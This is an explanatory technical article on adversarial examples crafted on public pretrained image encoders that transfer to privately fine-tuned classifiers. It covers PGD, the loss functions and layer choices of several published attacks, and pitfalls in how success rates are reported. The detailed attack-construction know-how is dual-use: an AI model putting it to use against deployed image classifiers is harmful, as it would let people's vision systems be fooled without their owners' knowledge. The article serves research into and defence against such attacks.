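# Adversarial attacks that transfer from public pretrained image encoders to models fine-tuned from them

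## What is a shared pretrained encoder, and what does an attacker gain from it?

A pretrained image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Its makers train it on a large dataset and publish it so that others can build on it. Someone who needs an image classifier for a particular job, such as telling aircraft models apart, usually downloads an encoder, attaches a small new network that takes the feature vector as input, and trains the combination on their own labelled pictures. This takes less data and computing time than training a classifier from scratch, and the result is usually more accurate.

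Fine-tuning a public encoder also means that most of the private classifier, or a similar version of it, is on a public website. An attacker can download the same encoder and compute small changes to an image that disturb the encoder's feature vector. The private classifier often misclassifies the changed images, even though the attacker has never had access to its weights. Researchers have studied this kind of attack since the early 2020s, mostly on image classification.

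### Encoders, heads and fine-tuning

The encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to a feature vector $f(x)$. The task head $g$ is the network on top of the encoder. For classification, it is often a single linear layer that gives each class a score. The encoder and head together form the downstream model $g(f(x))$, which predicts the class with the highest score. The encoder tends to place pictures of similar things close together in feature space, but it does not predict any of these classes by itself.

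Which images get similar vectors depends on the pretraining method, meaning the objective the encoder was trained on. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human-given labels for images. AugReg, a set of vision transformers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, is a public example. Contrastive learning, used in Google's SimCLR, needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of one picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give them similar vectors while pushing the vectors of different pictures apart. Masked-image reconstruction hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in, as in MAE, the "masked autoencoder". Image-text matching trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. Papers can classify the same encoder differently.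 *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts the popular encoder DINO as contrastive, while *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) puts it with methods that cluster images.

Some companies sell access to an encoder but keep its weights private. A customer sends in data and gets feature vectors back. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI and Clarifai as examples. The attacks described here mostly need the weights to compute gradients, so they apply to encoders that anyone can download.

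There are several ways to train a downstream model, and for an attacker the important difference between them is which weights change.

In linear probing (also called "probing", "linear evaluation" or "partial fine-tuning"), the user trains only the new linear classifier and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The encoder inside the private model is therefore identical to the public copy, so a perturbation moves an image's features by exactly the same amount in both. The classifier is the only part of the private model that the attacker doesn't know.

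Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also keeps the encoder's weights frozen, but adds small trainable parts inside it. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, write the general form for one layer as $W_0x + \Delta W x$, where $W_0$ holds the frozen weights and $\Delta W$ the learned addition. In LoRA, $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, a full update would train 589,824 entries, whereas a LoRA update of rank 8 trains 12,288, about 2% as many. Adapters are small modules that sit between the encoder's layers, or alongside them in the variant called AdaptFormer. People usually class BitFit as parameter-efficient fine-tuning too, although it adds nothing and instead retrains the encoder's existing bias terms.

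In full fine-tuning, all the encoder's weights train together with the head, starting from the public values. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, note that users typically give the encoder a smaller learning rate than the head, which limits how much its weights change.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of limited size to the image $x$. Most work on encoders requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget.

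Budgets differ a lot between studies, so their success rates are not directly comparable. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) allows changes of 0.05, or nearly 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Zheng and colleagues allow 10 steps (0.039), and Li and colleagues allow one (0.004). Zhang and colleagues report budgets of 0.5 and 2.0, presumably in brightness steps, since a change of 2.0 is impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

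The standard way to find a good perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and it repeats a simple update:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

Starting from the clean image or a random point near it, the attacker computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss $L$. The attacker then moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}$, brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range, back within those limits. Li and colleagues take 15 steps of a quarter of a brightness level each, with $\epsilon$ set to one level. A pixel value that keeps moving the same way therefore reaches its limit after four steps, and the remaining eleven can change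 it only if the direction reverses. Against a classifier, $L$ normally measures how badly the model predicts the correct label. An attacker who has only an encoder has no such labels and must define the loss on features.

An attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each image, called a sample-wise perturbation, or a single universal perturbation to apply to every image. A universal perturbation is harder to make because it has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen, but the attacker can reuse it. Ban and Dong point out that the attacker can make it before the victim starts fine-tuning. Sample-wise perturbations require the actual images, but the attacker can reduce the work per image by training a generator, a second network that outputs a tailored perturbation for any image it receives. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*.

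### What the attacker has and lacks

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can run PGD on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the target. The attacker can query the target many times and learn from its outputs. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of queries at somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. Alternatively, the attacker can use transfer, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights the attacker has, and hoping it also works on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines transfer strictly, requiring that the attacker make no queries to the target while generating the perturbation.

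An attack crafted on a public encoder is a transfer attack with a surrogate unusually well suited to the target. Zheng and colleagues observe that in most earlier transfer research, the surrogate and the target were separate models trained on the same dataset. With a public encoder, the datasets differ, often completely, but the target is fine-tuned from the surrogate's weights.

The attacker has the encoder's architecture and weights, but not the fine-tuned weights or any access to the fine-tuning process. In many studies, the attacker doesn't know the task either. Other assumptions vary. Ban and Dong compute their perturbations on ImageNet, the data used to pretrain most of their encoders. Zhou and colleagues give the attacker neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data, and by default use CIFAR-10, a small unrelated dataset, instead. Zheng and colleagues let the attacker see the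 test images, which sample-wise perturbations require.

Papers also use different names for this setting. Ban and Dong call it "quasi-black-box", and Zheng and colleagues call it "downstream transfer". Zhou and colleagues call the adversarial examples "downstream-agnostic" to stress that the attacker doesn't know the task. Arakelyan and colleagues use "grey-box", a term they extend to every degree of partial knowledge, from knowing only the encoder to knowing everything except the final weights.

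A public encoder gives an attacker free, unlimited access to gradients, without a suspicious stream of queries that the target's owner might notice. One perturbation may also work against many targets, because a popular encoder may be part of any number of downstream models with unrelated owners. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies classifiers for EEG (brain-wave) recordings, describes this as a shared upstream risk and argues that keeping the downstream weights private does not necessarily remove it.

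These attacks depend on two conditions that usually get little discussion. The attacker must know or guess which encoder the target was fine-tuned from, and must be able to alter images before the target processes them. Altering images is easy for someone uploading a file and much harder for someone standing in front of a camera. Zhou and colleagues also test adversarial patches, which are visible patterns confined to a small area of the image, partly because they are easier to use in the physical world.

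The defender's position is roughly the reverse of the attacker's. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) assumes a defender who had no say in the pretraining and may not know its data or method, but who has the released encoder and fully controls the fine-tuning.

### What a success rate counts

Nearly every study reports an "attack success rate", which usually includes images that the model already got wrong without the attack. It is therefore not the share of images on which the attack made the difference. Ban and Dong define it as the classification error on the whole test set after adding the perturbation, and Zheng and colleagues follow them. Arakelyan and colleagues use the same count but call it "transfer success rate".

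Some papers use other measures. One is the share of predictions that change, whether or not they were originally correct. Zhou and colleagues state the attacker's goal this way. Ban and Dong do too in their formal problem statement, but they then measure total error. Zhang and colleagues report a decline ratio, the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, Lei and colleagues count only the images that the model assigns to the chosen class and call the result the targeted fooling rate.

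If a model misclassifies 5% of clean images and 40% of perturbed ones, perturbing a test set of 1,000 images raises the number of errors from 50 to 400.

| Measure | Value for this model |
|---|---|
| Total error on perturbed images (the usual "success rate") | 40% |
| Rise in error | 35 percentage points |
| Decline ratio | 36.8% |
| Share of originally correct images that become wrong | 36.8% to 42.1% |
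| Share of predictions that change | 35% to 45% |

Two rows give ranges because perturbations sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one or a different wrong one, and we can't tell how often from the two error rates. We also can't calculate the targeted fooling rate from them.

The choice of measure hardly matters for this model, but it does when the clean error is large or the attack is weak. As a control, Ban and Dong brightened every pixel by 0.05, the whole budget, with no optimisation. Against downstream models built on a SimCLR encoder (a ResNet-50), this "attack" had an average success rate of 13.8% over ten datasets. The models' average clean error was 13.6%, so practically all of the apparent success was ordinary mistakes.

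Zheng and colleagues' results include less obvious cases. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, their fully fine-tuned MAE model has a clean accuracy of 48%, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 52%. When they tried Ban and Dong's universal perturbation on fully fine-tuned DINO models, the average success rate was 23.0%. Those models' average error on clean images works out to 11.7%, so errors they made without any attack account for about half of that success rate.

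At the upper end, the problem is that chance-level error depends on the number of classes. Suppose a test set has $k$ classes with equally many images in each, and a model's output is no longer related to the true class. Whether the model guesses uniformly or gives every image the same answer, it is right on a fraction $1/k$ of the images. Chance-level error is therefore 90% for 10 classes, 97.3% for 37 and 99% for 100.

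Success rates near these values mean that the output carries almost no information about the image's true class, and the differences between them reflect only the number of classes. Zheng and colleagues applied Ban and Dong's perturbation to MAE models fine-tuned with AdaptFormer. The success rate was 90.00% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 97.27% on cat and dog breeds (37 classes), 99.00% on aircraft (100 classes) and 99.01% on food dishes (101 classes). A model that gave the same answer for every image would produce these rates, and these models were very likely doing that. The higher rate on food therefore doesn't show that the food classifier is weaker than the CIFAR-10 classifier.

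Averages over datasets have the same ceiling. For the ten test sets that Ban and Dong share with Zheng and colleagues, chance-level error averages about 95% or 96%. The exact value depends on how one treats SVHN, a set of house-number digits with unequal classes. The digit 1 makes up about a fifth of the test images, so a constant answer of "1" would be wrong only about 80% of the time. Ban and Dong report an average of 95.3% against models built on MAE, which they describe as close to random output. An attack that scores a point more or less on such models is not meaningfully better or worse. *SW-ProxyCE* reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class separately, so a constant answer always scores exactly $1/k$ even when the classes are unequal.

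Total error can understate how much control an attacker has over a model's output. In the targeted attacks of Lei and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the downstream task, the targeted fooling rate averages 100% over ten encoders, while the models' accuracy on the same images is about 10%. The models assign every image to the attacker's chosen class, which is the correct class for about a tenth of them. The total error is therefore about 90%, no higher than if the attack had made the output random.

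Error can also go above chance, which is 90% for ten classes. To make a ten-class model wrong on every image, an attack has to steer each image away from its own class, and that takes information about that image. Some of the sample-wise attacks by Zheng and colleagues get slightly past 90% error on ten-class datasets, as one would expect if they push each image's features away from their original values.

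### White-box robustness and transfer are different quantities

Researchers who call a fine-tuned model vulnerable can mean two things, which they don't always distinguish. The model may have poor white-box robustness, meaning that an attacker with access to the model itself can fool it, or it may be vulnerable to transfer, meaning that perturbations made on the public encoder also fool it.

The best possible white-box attack is at least as damaging as any transfer attack with the same perturbation budget, because a white-box attacker could use the same perturbation. A model that withstands all white-box attacks within that budget is therefore also safe from attacks made with the encoder. Measured results can break this rule because actual PGD runs only approximate the best possible attack. But a model can be vulnerable to white-box attacks and still resist transfer attacks if its weaknesses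 have nothing to do with its encoder. The public copy is then of little use to the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues measured both by comparing models fine-tuned from an ImageNet encoder with scratch-trained models, which have the same design but are trained on the downstream task alone. In the white-box test, PGD used each model's own gradients at the 0.5 budget. On the cat and dog breeds, the attack reduced accuracy from 60.6% to 40.2% for the scratch-trained model, from 89.8% to 15.7% for the fully fine-tuned model, and from 86.5% to 3.4% for the linearly probed one. The fine-tuned models were more fragile, but this alone doesn't show that their weakness came from the encoder, or that anybody could exploit it without their weights.

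A universal perturbation made on the pretrained model was applied unchanged to models fine-tuned from it and to models trained from scratch. It caused an obvious loss of accuracy in the fine-tuned models and a trivial one in the scratch-trained models. The comparison matters because a strong enough pattern might damage any classifier, whether or not it is related to the encoder. The result is direct evidence of inherited vulnerability, a specific weakness passed from the encoder to the models built on it.

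The scratch-trained models were not generally robust. At the larger budget of 2.0, white-box PGD cut their accuracy to 5.5% on the cat and dog breeds and to 1.1% on CIFAR-10. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the universal pattern, because a tailored white-box attack is much stronger. Still, a model can be highly vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights while being largely unaffected by a pattern made on another encoder.

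This distinction limits what we can conclude from studies that measure only one of the two. Li and colleagues tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning on a dataset of 256 object categories. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after about 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy rose to around 90%. They attacked each fine-tuned model using its own gradients. An attacker with only the public encoder wouldn't have those gradients, and these measurements don't show how much less effective their attacks would be.

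## How can an attack be built from an encoder that gives no class predictions?

Projected gradient descent needs a loss to increase, but the usual classification loss can't be computed from an encoder alone. A typical vision transformer encoder turns an image into 768 numbers, none of which is a score for a class such as "cat" or "aircraft".

An attacker can add a classifier to the encoder. Ban and Dong did this to test an older universal attack. They fitted a linear head for ImageNet's classes to a SimCLR encoder (a ResNet-101) and computed a universal perturbation against the combined model. It caused 88% error on ImageNet but an average of 44% on ten downstream tasks. A perturbation they made from features alone caused 37% error on ImageNet and 67% on the downstream tasks. The two attacks differ in more than their use of labels, but the result fits the idea that a label-based perturbation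 exploits the boundaries between ImageNet classes, which a downstream head doesn't have.

Arakelyan and colleagues also consider attackers who fine-tune their own surrogate model on a guessed task, then attack it with an ordinary classification loss. The attack's success depends on how much the attacker knows about the target's fine-tuning.

Five published attacks use neither labels nor a head. They change the encoder's features and rely on that change to make the fine-tuned model's unknown head give a wrong answer.

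### From a change in features to a wrong answer

A linear head shows why this is harder than it sounds. Write $z = f(x)$ for the clean features, and suppose the head gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$. A perturbation moves the features by $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$. If the model originally prefers class $a$, class $b$ overtakes it only when

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot\Delta \;>\; \text{the original lead of } a \text{ over } b.$$

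Suppose class $a$ scores 2 higher than class $b$ and the vector $w_b - w_a$ has length 1. Moving the features by 2.1 along that vector reverses the ranking of the two classes, while moving them by 50 at right angles to it leaves the gap between the scores unchanged. With ten classes, the differences between weight vectors span at most nine dimensions. If the feature vector has 768 dimensions, the features can move in at least 759 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

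The attacker doesn't know the weights $w$, so a large change in features may not change the predicted class. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that even a large perturbation may leave an image inside the region of its own class. They add that fine-tuning shifts the boundaries between classes, so an image that the attacker pushed just across a boundary on the public encoder may end up back on the correct side in the private model.

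Each attack therefore replaces the unknown quantity with one the attacker can measure on the public encoder. Choosing what to measure, and at which layer, amounts to guessing what fine-tuning will leave intact.

### Turning the output features away from the clean image

The simplest design is the "backbone attack" by Arakelyan and colleagues, who call it naive. It is ordinary projected gradient descent with a new loss:

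$$L(x,\tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed one. The loss is 0 when the two images' feature vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The attacker runs the clean image through the encoder once and stores the output as a constant. They then add random noise, drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, to every pixel value and repeat the usual update, starting from the noisy image. The attack needs no training and no data other than the image being attacked.

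The random noise at the start matters more than it does in an attack with labels. The loss can't go below 0, and it equals 0 at the clean image, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. We can also see this from the formula. Writing $u$ and $u_0$ for the perturbed and clean feature vectors scaled to length 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed features $\tilde z$ is

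$$-\frac{1}{\|\tilde z\|}\big(u_0 - \cos(\tilde z, z)\,u\big).$$

At the clean image, $u = u_0$ and the cosine is 1, so the bracket is zero and so is the gradient. The update uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero. Apart from rounding errors, an attack that started at the clean image would therefore never leave it. Arakelyan and colleagues' pseudocode makes the random start optional, but this loss needs one. A classification loss normally works without a random start, because the clean image is rarely an exact minimum of that loss.

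A little noise is enough to get going. For small $\delta$, the loss is approximately quadratic:

$$L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} M \delta, \qquad M = \frac{J^{\top} P J}{\|z\|^2}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels, and $P$ removes the part of the response that only lengthens or shortens the feature vector. The gradient is then $M\delta$. Multiplying by $M$ magnifies the parts of $\delta$ that turn the feature vector most and shrinks the rest. The attack starts from random noise, which contains some of every pattern of pixel change, so the first steps strengthen the patterns to which the encoder is most sensitive.

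Cosine similarity suits this purpose fairly well because it ignores the length of the feature vector. Doubling the length of $z$ doubles every $w_c \cdot z$ and leaves the ranking of classes unchanged, at least for a linear head without the constants $b_c$. An attack could increase a loss based on ordinary distance just by lengthening the feature vector, with little effect on the prediction.

The backbone attack targets the encoder's final output, which the head takes as input. Under linear probing, the encoder stays the same, so the attack requires no assumptions about fine-tuning. If the user has also trained the encoder, the attack depends on the private encoder still responding to the pixel changes much as the public one does, which the loss does not make more likely.

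### Enlarging the activations of the first layer

Ban and Dong designed a universal pattern, which they call a Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbation (PAP), to keep working after fine-tuning. They compared the weights of fine-tuned and public models layer by layer and found that later layers changed more than early ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which all photographs share, so training on new pictures changes them little. The attack therefore targets the first layer.

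The base version of the loss is

$$L_{\text{base}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\Big[\big\|f^{k}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2\Big],$$

where $f^k$ is the output of layer $k$, $D_p$ is the pretraining dataset and $k = 1$ by default. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the activations in that layer. Ban and Dong minimise the loss by stochastic gradient descent on $\delta$, and because of the minus sign this makes the activations as large as possible on average over many ImageNet pictures. They call the method the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack, or L4A.

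This loss measures how strongly the layer responds, not how far the pattern moves an image's features from their clean values. The clean image is therefore generally not a minimum, and the optimisation doesn't have the zero-gradient problem of the cosine loss.

To explain why stronger activations might cause mistakes, Ban and Dong looked at the feature maps of a model fine-tuned to recognise cars. On a clean picture, the model responded to parts such as tyres and lamps. With the pattern added, activations rose everywhere and hid the useful ones.

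Ban and Dong divide every network into five parts and call each part a "layer". In their vision transformer, layer 1 is the first of twelve transformer blocks, and layer 2 is the next three.

The two-layer version, L4A-fuse, adds the activations of the second part:

$$L_{\text{fuse}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\Big[\big\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\big\|f^{2}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

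The number $\lambda$ is the weight of the second layer. Ban and Dong also tried adding layers 3 to 5 to the loss when attacking a SimCLR ResNet-50. The average success rate barely changed when these layers had a small weight, and fell by about ten percentage points when they dominated the loss. This supports using early layers, at least for that encoder.

The noise version, L4A-ugs, deals with a different problem. Downstream datasets differ from ImageNet in their average brightness and contrast, and a pattern optimised only on ImageNet might work only at ImageNet's levels. Ban and Dong therefore return to a single layer and add synthetic images of pure random noise:

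$$L_{\text{ugs}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|f^{k}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\big\|f^{k}(n+\delta)\big\|_F^2\Big], \qquad n \sim N(\mu,\sigma)$$

Each noise image is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu$ is sampled uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6 and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is sampled uniformly from 0.05 to 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This method is called "uniform Gaussian sampling". Noise images have no edges or objects that could combine with the pattern, so the second term favours a pattern that excites the layer regardless of what is in the picture. Random means and deviations worked better than ImageNet's fixed values on two SimCLR encoders and gave the same average success rate on an MAE encoder.

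All three versions rely on a disturbance in the first layer persisting through every later layer, including those that fine-tuning has changed most. Ban and Dong's tests of single layers suggest that this is likely to hold for universal patterns, because on downstream tasks the patterns worked better the earlier the layer they attacked. On ImageNet, without fine-tuning, attacking the middle layers worked better.

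Ban and Dong tested each pattern at four points between 1,000 and 60,000 iterations and reported the best performance. This favours the attacker, because someone with no access to the downstream task could not tell which of the four to use.

### Choosing the layer for each image

The Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) by Zheng and colleagues goes back to cosine similarity and to a separate perturbation for each image. It applies only to vision transformers because it relies on how they represent images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. The base-sized model has 196 patch tokens and one summary token, each with 768 numbers. Every layer takes in these 197 tokens and outputs 197 new ones.

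Zheng and colleagues compare each token of the clean image with the corresponding token of the perturbed image and average the results:

$$\mathrm{ATCS}^k(x,x') = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\; f^k(x')_t\big)$$

This is the average token cosine similarity at layer $k$, where $T$ is the set of tokens. It equals 1 for an unperturbed image. The attack lowers it step by step:

$$x'_{s+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_s - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\,\mathrm{ATCS}^k(x,x'_s)\big)\big\}$$

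The paper prints this update with a plus sign, which would make the two sets of features more alike. The attack described in the text minimises their similarity, so the sign should be a minus. The attack again starts from the clean image plus uniform random noise, which this loss needs for the same reason as the backbone attack does.

A simpler choice would be to string all the tokens together into one vector of 151,296 numbers and take a single cosine. Zheng and colleagues argue that in so many dimensions, cosine similarities between different samples tend towards the same value and become uninformative. There is also a more elementary difference. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the clean and perturbed tokens, and $A$ and $B$ the long vectors made from them, then

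$$\cos(A,B) = \sum_t \frac{\|a_t\|\,\|b_t\|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}\cos(a_t,b_t).$$

The single cosine gives more weight to tokens with longer vectors, so a few of them can dominate it, while the average weights every image patch equally. The average did slightly better in most of Zheng and colleagues' tests, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

They also tried the squared-norm idea in their own setting, replacing the similarity with the size of the perturbed activations. This loss did worse than most of the others they tested, although Ban and Dong's universal pattern is based on it. A sample-wise attacker knows the clean features and can push the perturbed features directly away from them. Enlarging the activations doesn't necessarily do that. If every number in every token doubled, the norm would double, but each token would still point in its original direction.

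The main novelty of DTA is the rule for choosing layers, which runs separately for each image:

1. Attack layer 1 alone. If its ATCS falls below a threshold, 0.25 in the main experiments, stop and use this perturbation.
2. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and attack the later two-thirds of the network all at once, by lowering the sum of the layers' similarities. In a 12-layer model these are layers 4 to 12.
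3. Rank those layers by the ATCS that each has reached, and keep the lowest four.
4. Start from fresh noise once more and attack only these four layers together.

Attacking every layer separately would show which is weakest, but a 12-layer model would need twelve runs. Zheng and colleagues found that a joint attack ranks the layers similarly, so their rule needs at most three runs. In a 12-layer model, the rule never considers layers 2 and 3.

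Unlike Ban and Dong, who choose the layer that fine-tuning changes least, Zheng and colleagues mostly choose the layers that the attack can change most. They assume that severe damage to the public encoder's features predicts errors in the private model. They try layer 1 first, reasoning that low-level features transfer more easily, but keep the result only if the damage is large enough.

To support the assumption, they attacked different layers of three encoders and tested the perturbed images on models fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the only downstream dataset in this test. The lower the ATCS, the higher the success rate, whichever layer they attacked. They tested the rule itself on ten datasets, where on average it beat attacking any one fixed layer or all layers together. The layers with the lowest ATCS differed between pretraining methods, so a fixed choice that suits one encoder can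 be a poor choice for another.

### Training a generator to make one pattern

AdvEncoder, by Zhou and colleagues, produces a universal perturbation like Ban and Dong's, but the attacker trains a generator to produce the pattern instead of optimising its pixel values directly. The generator is a network $G$ that takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs a pattern. The vector stays fixed, so the generator has only one output at any point in training, and training it improves that pattern indirectly. Zhou and colleagues expect this to give patterns that work on more images. When they optimised the pattern directly with the same losses, the attack did worse.

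The training data can be any collection of unlabelled pictures. The attacker adds the current pattern to each, runs the results through the frozen encoder and adjusts the generator to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_G = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \beta L_{\text{hfc}} + \lambda L_{q}, \qquad \alpha = 1,\; \beta = 5,\; \lambda = 1$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ adapts InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive pretraining. Write $S$ for cosine similarity, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ for image $x_i$ with the pattern added, and $\tau$ for a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity:

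$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log\frac{\exp\big(S(f(x_i^{\text{adv}}), f(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(S(f(x_i^{\text{adv}}), f(x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

In contrastive pretraining there is a minus sign in front, and minimising the loss makes two versions of the same picture more alike. Without the minus sign, training does the opposite. Splitting the logarithm shows two effects:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{S(f(x_i^{\text{adv}}), f(x_i))}{\tau} - \log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(S(f(x_i^{\text{adv}}), f(x_j))/\tau\big)$$

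Lowering the first part of the loss moves the perturbed features away from their clean version, as in the backbone attack. The second part, which the plain cosine loss lacks, also moves them toward the features of other pictures. Many of those pictures belong to other classes, so this direction is more useful than just moving away from the clean features, and it partly addresses the concern that the features could move without leaving their class.

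Zhou and colleagues' own answer to that worry is the high-frequency loss:

$$L_{\text{hfc}} = -\big\|H(x^{\text{adv}}) - H(x)\big\|_2$$

The filter $H$ keeps only the high-frequency part of an image, which contains edges and fine texture, and removes smooth areas of colour. Earlier research found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so changing the texture as much as possible should cause an image to be misclassified. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a substitute for the guidance labels normally give.

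This loss does not depend on the encoder. If the filter is linear, as frequency filters usually are, then $H(x+\delta) - H(x) = H(\delta)$, so the loss does not depend on the image either, except where pixel values hit the limits of the valid range. It favors patterns with a lot of fine detail. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack did worse without this loss, so the preference seems to help, but it is an assumption about image models in general rather than something learned from the public encoder.

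The quality loss is meant to keep the change small:

$$L_q = \big\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\big\|_2$$

The effect of the quality loss depends on the other two losses. For a pattern that consists entirely of high frequencies, $\|H(\delta)\|_2$ and $\|\delta\|_2$ are equal. With the published weights, the high-frequency and quality losses add up to $-5\|\delta\|_2 + \|\delta\|_2 = -4\|\delta\|_2$, which falls as the pattern gets stronger. The quality loss therefore discourages smooth changes of colour but does little to limit fine texture. The clipping step limits fine texture by forcing every value of the pattern into the budget of 10 brightness steps after each round of training.

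The same framework can produce a patch. The attacker then replaces part of the image instead of adding to all of it:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1-m) + G(z)\odot m$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Zhou and colleagues put the patch in the bottom right corner, where it covers 3% of the image.

AdvEncoder's adversarial loss acts on the encoder's final output, the part of the network that Ban and Dong avoid. Zhou and colleagues accept that fine-tuning moves the class boundaries there, and try to compensate by pushing the features of perturbed images far from those of clean ones. In their plots of the feature space, the perturbed images form a separate cluster, well away from all the clean images. The assumption is that a moderate shift in the boundaries won't put these images back in their correct classes.

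### Steering towards a chosen image

The attacks so far make the model give a wrong answer, but don't control which one. To get a particular answer, an attacker normally lowers the loss for that answer's label, which is impossible when the label set is unknown. The Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack (TDAA), which Lei and colleagues published in May 2026, uses an image in place of the label.

The attacker picks a "threat image" $x_t$ and perturbs other images until the encoder gives them nearly the same features as $x_t$. If the features were exactly the same, every possible head would have to treat the two images alike, because it would receive identical inputs:

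$$f(x+\delta) = f(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; g\big(f(x+\delta)\big) = g\big(f(x_t)\big)$$

In practice the match is only approximate. For a linear head we can work out how close it has to be. Suppose the head assigns the threat image to class $a$, with a lead of $m_b$ over each other class $b$, and the perturbed image's features miss those of the threat image by a vector $e$. The head is certain to give the same answer if

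$$\|e\| < \frac{m_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|} \quad\text{for every other class } b.$$

The attack is therefore easier when the model is confident about the threat image. If the threat image is near a class boundary, even a small error can make the attack fail.

The attacker chooses a picture for the perturbed images to match, and so controls their label only indirectly. Lei and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers using threat images from a dataset of ten animals, including a spider and a butterfly. CIFAR-10 has no class for either. The classifier still assigns the spider to one of its ten classes, and the attack succeeds if the perturbed images get the same class. An attacker who wants a specific label has to find a picture that the private model will give that label.

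Feature matching is about a decade old. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that perturbs an image until its representation at a hidden layer resembles that of a target picture from another class. The attack needs a target picture and a choice of layer, but no target label. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that uses a squared-distance loss and can target any feature vector, whether or not it comes from a real picture. Lei and colleagues apply feature matching to a public encoder whose downstream head the attacker has never seen, and they train a generator to produce the perturbations.

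Unlike AdvEncoder's generator, this one takes the image itself as input and returns a perturbation made for it, so that $x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(x)$. The attacker trains it on unlabelled pictures, with the encoder frozen, to minimise

$$L = \alpha\,\big\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x_t)\big\|_2 + \big\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\big\|_2, \qquad \alpha = 2.$$

The first term of the generator's training loss is the distance between the perturbed image's features and the threat image's features at the encoder's output. The second term keeps the change to the picture small. The attacker also clips the perturbation to the budget, but when Lei and colleagues removed the second term, the perturbed images looked different from the originals, so clipping alone didn't keep the changes hard to see. Once trained, the generator perturbs a new image in a single pass, without gradient steps. But the training loss depends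 on the threat image, so the attacker must train a new generator for each threat image.

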